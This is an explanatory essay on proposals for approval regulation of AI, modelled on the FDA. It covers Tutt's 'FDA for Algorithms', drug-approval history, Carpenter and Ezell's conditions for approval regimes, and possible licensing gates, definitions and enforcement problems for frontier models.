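# An FDA for AI: Approval Regulation from Tutt's Proposal to the Carpenter–Ezell Analysis

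## Drug approval and Tutt's proposal for an FDA for algorithms

An "FDA for AI" is a proposed government agency that would decide whether companies may release certain artificial intelligence systems, much as the United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether they may sell new medicines. A developer would have to test its system, submit the results to the agency and wait for a decision. Releasing the system without permission would be illegal. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this kind of arrangement approval regulation. The lawyer Andrew Tutt argued at length for such an agency in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), when the systems in the news played Go and steered cars. His argument relies on the FDA's procedure for drugs and the disasters that led to it.

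### One drug's path to market

A company with a molecule that looks promising in animals must file an Investigational New Drug application before giving the molecule to people. The application includes the animal and toxicity data, manufacturing details, the plan of each study and information about the investigators. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients, the agency's reviewers then have 30 days to respond. They can impose a "clinical hold" if the trial would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk, if the investigators lack qualifications or if the application leaves out too much about the dangers. Holds are rare, and reviewers more often send comments and let the trial go ahead.

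Phase 1 involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, and lasts several months. Researchers adjust the dose and watch for side effects. About 70% of drugs go on to Phase 2, which involves up to several hundred patients with the disease. That is too few to show that the drug works, and the researchers mainly want more safety data and a better design for the next trial. About a third of drugs move on to Phase 3, which enrols 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years and requires the company to demonstrate a benefit. The FDA estimates that 25 to 30% of drugs advance from this phase. Together, these rates imply that about six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human testing advance past Phase 3.

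The company then assembles a dossier, the New Drug Application, which must contain the proposed label and every study the company has run, favourable or not. Reviewers can reject an incomplete dossier but must tell the company within 60 days, according to FDA slides. They have six to ten months to review a complete one, according to the FDA's *Step 4*. A medical officer and a statistician review the clinical data, and a pharmacologist reviews the animal studies. Inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated, manipulated or withheld data. A senior official decides the fairly narrow question of whether the drug is safe and effective for its intended use in the population that the company studied.

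After approving a drug, the regulator can still order further trials (Phase 4, with several thousand patients), collect reports of adverse events, change the label or, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, take the drug off the market.

The FDA chooses how much evidence to require, and it changed its requirement this year. For decades it normally expected two successful large trials. In February, Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, announced that one trial plus supporting evidence would now usually be enough. Martin Makary was then the FDA's commissioner and Vinay Prasad ran its centre for biological products. They acknowledge that a useless drug has about 250 chances in 10,000 of passing one trial by luck, compared with about 6 in 10,000 of passing two. But they argue that biologists now often know how a drug works, and that this knowledge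 can partly replace a second trial. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former senior FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

### The disasters behind the procedure

The first federal drug law, the Food and Drug Act of 1906, set minimum standards of purity and required honest labels. Anyone could still sell any drug that contained no narcotics. In 1937 a Tennessee manufacturer mixed sulfanilamide, an effective but foul-tasting antibacterial, with sweet-tasting diethylene glycol to make it palatable to children. Diethylene glycol is an antifreeze and a deadly poison, and the company did not test the mixture on people or animals. As the deaths mounted, the company tried to recall the mixture informally without telling anyone why. More than a hundred people died, many of them children,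 before the FDA tracked down the remaining stock. The next year Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which authorised the agency to review drugs before sale.

The 1938 law had two large gaps. It did not specify what testing a company had to do, and doctors could give an unapproved drug to as many patients as they liked if they called the work an experiment. When the American manufacturer of thalidomide, a sedative already on sale abroad, applied for approval in the fall of 1960, nobody had run a controlled trial, and the firm had already distributed tens of thousands of experimental doses. The FDA held up the application for a year, apparently because the company's claims did not match even cursory animal studies. During that year, doctors discovered that the drug caused birth defects. Thousands of children worldwide were born with severe disabilities, including a handful in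 the United States whose mothers had taken the experimental doses.

In 1962, Congress closed the gaps by adding safeguards for human testing and requiring controlled trials of both safety and efficacy. The expectation of two trials also dates from the 1960s, according to Eyewire's *FDA officially shifts to one trial standard for new drug approvals*.

Tutt reads this history as a pattern of crisis followed by new powers, and wants legislators to grant powers over algorithms before a crisis occurs. The way thalidomide's harm was discovered fits his reading less well. No American trial revealed it, and the warning came from the drug's use abroad while the FDA delayed approval. A company can release software in every country on the same day, which leaves a cautious regulator with no other country's experience to learn from.

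### What Tutt wanted the agency to do

Tutt worked at the Department of Justice when he wrote the article, which gives his personal views. He is concerned with machine learning, in which engineers train a program on data instead of writing out its rules. One of his examples is Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Watson answered "Toronto" to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities". Its engineers could suggest several explanations but did not know which was right, and they had no ready way to stop it from making the same mistake again. The mistake was harmless in a quiz, but Tutt expected similar programs to run power grids and assist in surgery.

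When such a program harms people, Tutt argues, the law will struggle in three ways. Responsibility will be hard to measure, because a self-driving car might cause one accident to avoid a worse one, and lawyers have no settled idea of what counts as negligence by an algorithm. The harm will also be hard to trace to its source. If hiring software turns away members of one group, the reason could be a programmer's typo, skewed training data, social prejudice reflected in the data, or chance. And courts will have trouble assigning blame to a person or company, since one firm may write the code, another sell the training data, and a third modify the result for a purpose neither of the others imagined.

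Tutt would have the agency begin by sorting algorithms, so that it could leave most of them alone. He offers this scale as one possibility:

| Type | Nickname | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White Box | Follows a predetermined set of instructions |
| 1 | Grey Box | Not deterministic, but easy to predict and explain |
| 2 | Black Box | Has emergent properties that make it difficult or impossible to predict or explain |
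| 3 | Sentient | Can pass a Turing test, which Tutt equates with reaching or exceeding human intelligence |
| 4 | Singularity | Can improve itself recursively |

The scale is a poor guide to danger. A film recommender can be a black box, yet Tutt himself says that nobody need worry if it fails, while a fully deterministic program can kill if it controls a dangerous machine. The name "Sentient" is also misleading, since a Turing test checks whether a program can pass for a person in conversation, not whether it can feel. Tutt does say elsewhere that the agency should weigh potential for harm, in ordinary use and in misuse, but the scale leaves this out.

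Tutt's proposed agency would have powers ranging from mild to severe. At the mild end, it would publish standards for design, testing and performance, and work out how to divide liability among coders, distributors and users. It could also require varying degrees of disclosure. Outside organisations might certify code or training data in confidence, or companies might describe in general terms how an algorithm works and which errors it tends to make. In serious cases, the agency could compel companies to publish technical details, overriding state protection of trade secrets.

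Pre-market approval is the most severe power, and Tutt reserves it for certain algorithms in certain applications. The company would have to substantiate its safety claims through studies it had designed with the agency. The agency could also limit its approval. For example, it might clear a driving algorithm only as cruise control on highways and penalise anyone who used it elsewhere. That would be stricter than the rule for medicines, because American doctors may lawfully prescribe an approved drug for conditions not on its label.

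### Why a single federal agency

Courts act after harm has occurred. Tutt thinks this is acceptable for most products, because lawsuits and lost reputation correct mistakes quickly enough. He doubts it will work for algorithms, which may do small harms that add up over years, or fail very rarely but very badly. State regulation would add fifty different standards for products that naturally cross state lines. He expects developers to prefer one national rule, especially if it shields them from local liability.

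Tutt's case against leaving the job to existing agencies is more open to dispute. He argues that the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly a plane, and that two regulators, each with too few experts, could then treat it differently. He borrows Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren's point about consumer credit, where some agencies had the authority to protect consumers and another had the motivation, but none acted. Tutt admits that one powerful agency is a tempting target for industry influence, but he considers inconsistent regulation and inaction the more likely danger.

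Yet Tutt's own sample standards come from specialists in each field. His limit for self-driving cars uses figures from the federal road-safety agency. His standard for hiring software, which says the software may not underrepresent any protected group by more than 20%, adapts a rule from federal guidelines on employee selection. For trading algorithms, he picks price volatility, the usual measure of risk in finance. A central agency could supply knowledge of machine learning, but in each of these cases specialists had already worked out what to measure.

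### What 1.13 deaths per 100 million miles would take

The standard for self-driving cars is the most precise part of Tutt's article. It requires 95% statistical confidence that a car will have fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents and fewer than 80 injuries per 100 million miles. Tutt does not calculate how many miles a car would have to drive to show that it meets the standard.

If fatal accidents happen independently at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that a car's true rate is below the limit, the regulator needs a test that a car exactly at the limit would pass only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 makes *rn* roughly 3. With a permitted rate of 1.13 per 100 million miles, the car would have to drive about 265 million miles without a fatal accident.

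A thousand test cars, each covering 100,000 miles a year, would need more than two and a half years to drive the required 265 million miles without a fatal accident. If one occurs, the required distance rises to about 420 million miles. Even a car twice as safe as the standard would have only a 22% chance of completing the 265 million miles without a fatal accident, and one ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time. Injuries are more frequent than deaths, so testing for them takes far less driving. Under the same assumptions, fewer than four million miles without an injury would satisfy the injury limit.

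Testing on this scale already amounts to putting the product on the road. A fleet that barely met the standard would have about three fatal accidents during the test. Drug law requires a company to get permission before it gives an experimental drug to anyone, and Congress tightened that requirement after thalidomide, but Tutt's proposal has no equivalent step.

The same arithmetic applies to drug trials. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, the regulator can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. Rarer harms have to be found in studies after approval. Still, in both cases the regulator can count a defined event and divide it by a large number of patients or miles. A drug also stays the same throughout its trial, but if a developer retrains its driving software partway through testing, somebody has to decide whether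 the earlier miles still count.

### The analogy and the objections

Tutt compares algorithms with drugs because people use both without fully understanding them. Pfizer was developing Viagra for heart disease when it found a better use, and Rogaine, the hair-loss treatment, began as a drug for high blood pressure. For many drugs, nobody knows the precise mechanism. Regulators approve these drugs based on trials, and Tutt would let regulators approve opaque software the same way.

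This works well for self-driving cars but less well where nobody can say beforehand what failure would look like. Drug reviewers have a good idea of where to look. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage, for which researchers have developed a set of measurements and statistics. The FDA's new trial policy also complicates the comparison. Prasad and Makary accept a single trial largely because scientists can often explain how a drug works, and they warn that a product with a "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific mechanism of action" may still need a second. Tutt's black boxes would fit that description. If the FDA is the model, their opacity is a reason to require more testing than a typical new drug now gets.

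One of the three objections Tutt expects is that it is too soon to regulate. He replies that algorithms improve so quickly that there will be hardly any time between too soon and too late. His point about timing is fair, but legislators who act before the first disaster have to guess which tests would have caught it. When Congress acted in 1938 and 1962, it knew exactly what had gone wrong and could write rules against it.

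Tutt argues that algorithms are opaque, complex and occasionally dangerous, in response to the objection that they are the wrong kind of technology for FDA-style regulation. Those traits are a reason to want oversight, but whether approval in particular can work depends on the measurements, and the car is his only example with a measure of physical danger.

Tutt's weakest argument is his reply to the claim that regulation harms innovation. He says regulation will come anyway, so the choice is between piecemeal and well-planned regulation. He doesn't address how much money and time approval can take. Prasad and Makary cite estimates of 30 to 150 million dollars for a single pivotal trial and well over seven years to bring a drug to market. Tutt has no comparable figures for software and relies instead on the FDA's history, in which the agency outlasted its critics because the public wanted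 protection. That history includes the people killed by bad drugs but leaves out those who died waiting for good ones, who are the patients the objection is about.

### The independent agency after *Seila Law* and *Slaughter*

Tutt also wanted the agency to be independent of politics. His model was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress set up after the 2008 financial crisis. A single director ran it, and the president could remove that director only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Tutt thought this design made the CFPB nimble and powerful, but a federal appeals court had just ruled it unconstitutional. He noted that if the ruling stood, his agency would need several commissioners, like the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

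The Supreme Court has since struck down the removal protections in both designs. *Seila Law LLC v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) allowed the bureau to continue but held that the president could dismiss its single director at will. *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) held the same for the FTC's commissioners and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected them.

The ruling concerned only the FTC, but its reasoning applies well beyond it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can no longer protect commissioners from being fired without cause if they wield executive power, which includes issuing binding rules, judging cases in-house and suing in federal court. Tutt wanted his agency to do all three. On the same day, the justices upheld protection for the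 governors of the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new agency for algorithms could hardly claim. Congress could still give the agency several members and require a quorum or a supermajority before they act. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules might slow an agency down or stop it from acting at all, and Tutt liked the CFPB largely for its speed.

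None of this prevents Congress from creating an agency with the power to approve or refuse algorithms. The FDA has that power over drugs and has never had the protection that Tutt wanted. It belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services, and the president can dismiss its commissioner at will. Makary resigned in May 2026, three months after announcing the one-trial policy. Bascom and Cooper (2026) report in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* that his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, has since resigned too, effective December 4, and that the department has named Sara Brenner as the next acting commissioner. The head of an AI agency would hold office on the same terms, so a president who wanted a particular system released could replace the official who had refused it.

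## How approval regulation works and what it requires

Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell start by asking what makes the FDA's powers work for drugs, which Tutt did not ask when he borrowed those powers. Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has written a history of the FDA and built several mathematical models of its decisions. He and Ezell apply that work to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

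Carpenter and Ezell argue that FDA-style regulation links mandatory testing to a veto over some or all of a firm's research and development. They say it relies on assumptions about the product, the firms and what a regulator can measure, observe and enforce, and that frontier AI does not fit all of these assumptions. They suggest that governments might overcome some of the difficulties by trying out lighter rules and developing better tests.

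Carpenter and Ezell take no position on whether approval is the best or most efficient way to regulate even drugs. They also don't claim "an impossibility result" for AI, since new policies or changes in the industry could create the conditions that are missing today.

### Testing joined to a veto

Under approval regulation, as Carpenter and Ezell define it, a regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the data to decide whether to allow that step. Licensing is broader, because a government can require a licence but grant one to anyone who pays.

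*Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter 2024), an early draft of the Carpenter–Ezell paper, notes that businesses often have to pay a fee or complete a form before they may sell something. A fee keeps some sellers out but gives officials no information about the product. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to approval regulation, since it requires an assessment before anyone deploys a high-risk system. But that assessment checks whether the system conforms to standards, whereas a drug reviewer weighs the evidence about one drug and can refuse it.

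Disclosure rules give officials information but no power to block a release. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, made developers of some powerful models report certain test results to the government, but it did not make release depend on the results. Inspection also differs from approval. The FDA inspects food producers, but they can generally introduce a new food without asking the agency first.

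The veto gives firms a reason to run the tests properly, because the regulator will not approve a product without the results it asked for. Firms are much less diligent about the studies they owe after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

Approval also changes how firms behave before they apply. The regulator usually demands stronger evidence than a firm would want for itself, so the firm tests more. Most of the cost of approval comes from these tests, not the agency's review. Firms also want the regulator's good opinion, because it can improve a product's chances of approval and shorten the wait. Drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones, partly because of patents, so even a very profitable company depends on future approvals. A firm that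 plans to sell one product and then close has much less reason to care about the regulator's opinion.

### An invented example

To see how the veto changes a firm's decision to test, consider a hypothetical product with a 0.30 probability of being harmful. Society, including the firm, gains 10 from its release and loses 100 if it is harmful. The expected value of release is 10 − 100*p*, where *p* is the probability of harm, which is positive only when *p* is below 0.10. At 0.30 it is −20, so a regulator acting for society refuses approval.

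The firm earns 5 from release and pays 10 in damages if the product is harmful, so its expected payoff is 5 − 10*p*, where *p* is the probability of harm. At *p* = 0.30 the expected payoff is 2, and the firm would launch without testing.

Now suppose a test passes 90% of safe products and 10% of harmful ones. The chance of a pass is (0.70 × 0.90) + (0.30 × 0.10), or 0.66. Harmful products account for 0.03 of that 0.66, so a pass lowers the probability of harm to 0.03 / 0.66, or about 0.045, and the regulator approves. A failure raises it to 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79, and then even the firm would rather not launch. A firm that tests and launches only after a pass therefore expects 0.66 × (5 − 0.45), or 3, before paying for the test.

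| | No veto | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's expected payoff without testing | 2 (it launches) | 0 (the regulator refuses) |
| Firm's expected payoff with testing, before the cost of the test | 3 | 3 |
| Most the firm would pay for the test | 1 | 3 |

If the test costs 2, the firm will buy it only when the regulator has a veto. With the veto, the expected result for society is a gain of 3.6 before subtracting the cost of the test, instead of a loss of 20.

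With these numbers, a law that only required the test would work just as well, since the firm would drop a product that failed. The veto makes a difference when the evidence leaves the probability of harm between 0.10 and 0.50, where the firm wants to launch but the regulator would refuse approval. Suppose the only available test passes half of all harmful products. One pass would lower the probability of harm only to 0.19. If the firm could repeat the test and each result were independent, it would need three passes in total to bring the probability below 0.10.

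A veto can also stop worthwhile research. The first test is worth 3.6 to society, but the firm will pay at most 3. If the test costs 3.3, the firm abandons the product and nobody finds out whether it was safe.

### How long to keep testing

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a firm that pays for one experiment after another while the regulator watches the results. The firm stops when the evidence is good enough for approval or so bad that more research is not worth the money. In the invented example, a firm whose product had failed a test costing 2 would need two passes in a row to win approval. It has about a 17% chance of getting them, and that chance is worth only about 0.8 to the firm, so it gives up.

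A regulator that does not pay for research is tempted to keep asking for more of it. Firms expect this and give up sooner, including on products that further tests might have shown to be good. Henry and Ottaviani find that the regulator does better by committing beforehand to a more lenient standard than it would otherwise insist on, because firms then persist for longer. Firms also gain. Henry and Ottaviani associate the open-ended power to ask for more evidence with the 1938 drug law, and commitment to a standard with the 1962 amendments.

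Their comparison with a system in which firms decide when to stop research is less favourable to regulators. If research cost nothing and delay did no harm, a regulator committed to a standard would make no mistakes, while firms in control would get too many harmful products approved. But when research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, leaving the decision to firms tends to be better for society. This supports the argument that approval suppresses innovation. Even then, somebody has to look at trustworthy results and decide whether to accept the product, as doctors did in the early days of drug regulation. The model counts only the interests of the firm and of whoever accepts the product, so it is of little use for judging products that injure bystanders.

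The regulator in the invented example approves as soon as the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) explains why a real agency would wait longer. The agency can withdraw a dangerous drug, but it cannot recover the reputation it lost by approving the drug. Waiting gives the agency more evidence, though patients and companies grow impatient.

In Carpenter's model, the agency begins with the average danger of similar products, *m*, and updates it as the trial goes on. After a review of length *t* with total observed harm *x*, its estimate of the danger is

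(*m*/*s* + *x*/σ²) / (1/*s* + *t*/σ²)

where *s* is the variance in danger between products and σ² is the amount of random noise in the trial. Early in the review the estimate stays close to *m*. As *t* grows it approaches *x*/*t*, the rate of harm in the trial itself. The agency approves when the estimate falls to a threshold that allows for both the benefit of approval and the value of waiting to learn more. Waiting becomes less valuable as the evidence accumulates, so a level of estimated danger that was too high early in the review may be acceptable later.

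### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

A regulator can approve a bad product or refuse a good one. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting (2007) illustrate the first error with the arthritis drug Vioxx. Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes, and an FDA epidemiologist suggested that the drug had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths. Their example of the second error is beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs. One critic of the FDA estimated that the late arrival of a single beta-blocker caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting warn that this figure isn't based on a rigorous statistical method, which is a common problem with estimates of deaths from delay.

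In their model, both errors persist even when the regulator sees every test. The firm starts with a private estimate of its product's quality and can run up to two public experiments. A strong product needs one success to meet the regulator's standard and a weak one needs two, but after a single success the regulator cannot tell which kind it has. Refusing every product with one success would lose good products, while approving them all would lead firms with weak products to apply at once. Unless strong products are common, the regulator's best strategy is to approve only some products with one success, so it makes both kinds of mistake. Publishing test results therefore does not eliminate information asymmetry, the gap between what a firm knows about its product and what the regulator knows.

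The errors also depend on the size of the firm. Because tests are expensive for small firms, a small firm with a weak product is tempted to apply after one success and skip the next test. The regulator expects this and is stricter with small firms' early applications, so early wrong approvals are more likely to involve large firms. After long testing, the pattern reverses. A small firm that has kept paying for expensive tests appears to believe in its product, so the regulator trusts it more and approves more of its bad products. Carpenter and Ting compared their predictions with the FDA's record and found support for the surprising claim that, under particular conditions, larger firms' products lead to fewer wrong approvals.

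### Would licensing slow innovation and protect incumbents?

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson oppose AI licensing in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), predicting that it would cause technological stagnation. They point out that developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, so an official review could be out of date before it was finished. They add that each required sign-off would give opponents of AI another chance to block progress, and that developers might move abroad. They make the last three arguments against compulsory audits and impact assessments, but all three apply at least as strongly to approval, which makes the developer wait for a decision.

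*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) is more hopeful, arguing that approval for AI would have the "flexibility and agility that previous approval regimes lack" because Congress could let agencies write flexible rules. Such rules might reduce paperwork, but if most of the cost lies in the tests, as Carpenter and Ezell say it does for drugs, the savings will be much smaller than the paper suggests.

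The history of drug regulation gives some reason to doubt that strict rules must lose out to lax ones abroad. European countries long had easier approval standards than the United States and accepted cheaper trials. According to Carpenter and Ezell, Europe then moved towards the American approach, and many observers now consider Europe the stricter of the two.

Thierer and Chilson's other charge is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. They think an agency for a single industry is especially vulnerable, because the agency and the leading firms both dislike disruption. Companies that help design the rules can also burden their rivals with costs that they themselves can easily afford.

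Some supporters of regulation also have this worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants AI rules but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has again asked Congress to regulate frontier developers. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his proposals have met with a "chilly reception" outside the company.

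The economist George Stigler argued that we can find out whom a regulation is meant to serve by seeing who gains from it. Large drug companies seem to gain from approval. Carpenter's 2004 article cites findings that the FDA approves their products faster and that the 1962 amendments reduced innovation most among small firms. But Carpenter shows that an honest regulator could produce the same pattern. In his model, established firms have an advantage even when every firm has the same political influence and makes equally safe products.

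Large, established companies have an advantage partly because the regulator knows them. A regulator that has reviewed many of a company's products is less uncertain about the next one, so it has less to learn by waiting. A known company with a slightly worse than average safety record will sometimes get a faster decision than an unknown one. Companies also benefit from being first to market, because patients press hardest for a drug when they have no treatment. Once they have one, the agency is under less pressure to approve a second. Large companies can better afford to enter new markets early, and they can survive a delay that might ruin a start-up.

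This answers Stigler but only part of Thierer and Chilson's charge. Faster approvals for large firms do not prove that they have captured the agency. Carpenter suggests comparing firms that have submitted equal numbers of products. If the larger ones are not approved faster, familiarity is the better explanation. But start-ups are still at a disadvantage even if the agency has not been captured. If Congress shielded the agency from politics, that might weaken the advantage of arriving first, which comes from patients' pressure on the agency, but familiar firms would keep their advantage. Carpenter adds that capture, where it exists, can make these advantages larger. His model also takes the rules as given, so it cannot address the fear that leading AI companies will write them.

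### Six conditions behind drug approval

Carpenter and Ezell identify six conditions that support the FDA's system. The first is an identifiable regulated unit, the thing the regulator approves or rejects. For drugs, it is usually a molecule. The law helped create this condition by defining categories such as the "new molecular entity", so a regulator for another industry might do the same.

The regulator also needs to know which firms are doing the regulated work. Developing a drug is expensive, and a company has to claim the molecule publicly to get a patent, so the FDA can usually find the people responsible. The agency deals with the sponsor, the firm that prepares the application, even if someone else discovered the drug.

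Third, approval regulation requires tests that measure the risk. Drug reviewers usually know which harms to look for, and trials are large enough to estimate how often many of them occur. Researchers have also found measurements that can substitute for slower outcomes. For example, the FDA can judge a cancer drug by whether it shrinks tumours, before it knows how long patients live. Such substitutes took decades of research, and experts still argue about approvals that depend on them.

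Fourth, the regulator must be able to see when products are being tested. A company must register a drug with the FDA before testing it on people, and trials are hard to keep secret because they involve hospitals, funders and statisticians. Fifth, the regulator must also be able to see development and sale, or firms could avoid the tests altogether. Health insurers unintentionally help with this, because they generally pay only for recognised products from licensed providers. Some products still escape oversight, including dietary supplements and home-grown cannabis used for health.

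The last condition is an industry structure and institutions that support the other conditions. Doctors and other health professionals help enforce the rules and supply much of the science behind them. There are many drug companies, but few enough for the FDA to track, and fewer still work on any one disease. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with a few large firms, though they admit that nobody has proved it. Thierer and Chilson fear that licensing would concentrate the industry. If Carpenter and Ezell are right, that concentration would also make licensing easier to enforce.

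## Where a frontier AI licence would apply and who would need one

A drug reviewer knows that the thing to approve is a molecule and the party to deal with is its sponsor. Those are the first two of Carpenter and Ezell's conditions, and nobody has settled either for frontier AI. Licensing frontier models also requires choosing an approval gate, the point a developer may not pass without permission. Since 2023, senators, researchers and company executives have suggested gates before training, before internal use and before release.

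### Gates at release and gates before it

At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and frequent critic of the AI industry, asked for an "FDA-like regulatory regime for AI that evaluates large-scale deployment", in testimony that Carpenter and Ezell quote. Under such a rule, a company could train a model, use it in its own offices and try it on a few customers before any official looked at it. At the same hearing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an agency that would license any effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists, so a regulator who wants to apply Altman's threshold before training needs a forecast, or a proxy such as the amount of computation the developer plans to use.

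That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for an independent body that would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment and reporting incidents. The licence would be more like a bank's charter than a drug approval, because a company with a good testing programme might keep it even if one of its models tested badly.

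Markus Anderljung and co-authors, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), discussed licences both for deploying a frontier model and for developing one. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, based their proposal in *Safe Before Sale* (2023) on the FDA and wanted developers to prove a model was safe before it reached the market.

The argument for requiring approval at an earlier stage is that a model can do harm before its release. Carpenter and Ezell see little risk that anyone will seize and use a drug that has failed its trials. An unreleased model, however, is a file that a thief can copy, and staff may use it inside the company long before customers see it. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether developers should need approval for a large training run, for some later modifications or for operating a big data centre, but they do not design a system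 of staged approvals.

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes an approval scheme based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. It would cover any model that a developer plans to train with more than a set amount of computation. The developer first applies for a training authorisation, describing the model, the timetable, the capabilities it expects along the way and its safety and security measures. The regulator monitors the training and, while it is under way, works with the developer to list the requirements for legal deployment and plan experiments to check each one. The developer runs the experiments after training. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card with the conditions of lawful use, plus instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

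Writing the requirements during training lets the regulator respond to abilities that nobody forecast. But an AI developer would have committed a great deal of money, over a hundred million dollars for the most capable models of 2024, before it knew what requirements the finished model had to meet, whereas an aircraft maker can read most of the rules before it designs the wing. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, firms give up sooner when the regulator has not committed to a standard, and AI developers might do the same. *Certified Safe* lists five main challenges for the scheme, including the difficulty of writing specific and complete requirements and the possibility that a developer might use its model internally without permission.

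Dario Amodei's plan of November 2026, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, directly addresses internal use. Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators who work inside the companies. Amodei also suggests that the government should be able to block training or releases. That power would turn the wait into an approval gate, though a quick one by the FDA's standards. Without it, the wait would end whatever the evaluators found. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture.

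| Gate | Who has suggested it | What the regulator can examine | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | *Certified Safe*; Amodei, as a power to block | Plans, forecasts and security | Abilities that nobody forecast |
| Before internal use | Amodei, for work on the next model | The finished model | Use that the company hides |
| Before general release | Marcus; Stein and Dunlop; *Certified Safe* | The model with its safeguards | Theft and earlier internal use |
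| After a major change | Carpenter and Ezell, as a question | The altered model | Changes that nobody reports |

### One model and its descendants

Suppose a regulator approves a general-purpose model after checking that it refuses to help people break into computer networks. A second company then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a small set of examples, to answer questions about network security. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and may weaken the refusals that the regulator checked. There is a good case for treating the result as a new regulated unit. The second company should probably apply, because only it knows what it changed. But it may be a small firm that has never seen the original developer's test results. As Carpenter and Ezell point out, companies that deploy models may lack the expertise, money and access to test them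 as rigorously as the developer could.

Next, the company connects the model to software that can browse the web and run code. The weights stay the same, but a system that could only describe an attack can now attempt one. A regulator that identified models by their weights would miss this change, while treating every combination of model and tools as a new unit would require an application each time somebody added a tool. A workable compromise would be to test the original model with powerful tools attached and list in the approval the kinds of tool it covers. Only a company that went beyond the list would have to apply. Similarly, anyone who makes a major change to an approved aircraft design needs a supplemental certificate.

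Finally, a hospital buys the product to guard its network. The hospital decides which machines the system may disconnect, and a bad decision could cut off equipment in intensive care. Carpenter and Ezell, citing Stein and Dunlop, say regulators may want to approve deployers' actions as well as, or instead of, developers' actions. That seems right here, but the hospital can answer only for the setting, which the developer knows nothing about, and has no way to judge the model. Licensed doctors decide which patients get an approved drug, so drug regulators rarely have to divide responsibility like this, but AI has no equivalent profession yet.

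Having many modified versions of a model also makes incident reports harder to use. The FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because they took the same molecule. If a hundred companies have each altered a model, regulators may learn little about the other versions from a report on one.

### Definitions that are too broad or too narrow

No agency could review every altered model, so the law has to define which ones need review. If the definition is too broad, reviewers will spend their time on harmless systems and might overlook a dangerous one, but narrowing it too far would leave dangerous systems unreviewed.

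Training computation is a popular test because a developer knows the figure before training starts, but it is crude. When *Certified Safe* appeared in 2024, no existing model had crossed the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order. Thresholds also go out of date. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, a developer who needs eight times the threshold today will need only the threshold amount in three years, and soon afterwards will not need a licence. The regulator can keep lowering the threshold, but it will then cover more and more harmless models.

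### Copied weights and foreign developers

Requiring approval at release works best when the developer keeps the model on its own computers and customers reach it over the internet. The developer can then add safeguards or withdraw the model if a problem appears, much as a company can recall a drug. It can't do this once it has published the weights, because anyone can download them, remove the refusals by fine-tuning and keep a copy whatever the regulator decides later. Someone who steals the weights also bypasses the approval requirement.

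How much this weakens a licence depends on how far open models trail closed ones. If the gap is six months and a regulator holds back a closed model for a year, people will be able to download the same abilities elsewhere well before the year is over. A shorter delay could still be useful if defenders use it to fix their software.

Developers might also train a model without telling anyone. Carpenter and Ezell think that companies renting out computing power might notice, since training a frontier model takes a large data centre and a lot of electricity and money. This kind of detection works while only a few organisations can afford the training. Better algorithms make training cheaper, and improving an existing model can cost much less than training a new one. As costs fall, there will be more developers to watch, and each will be harder to spot.

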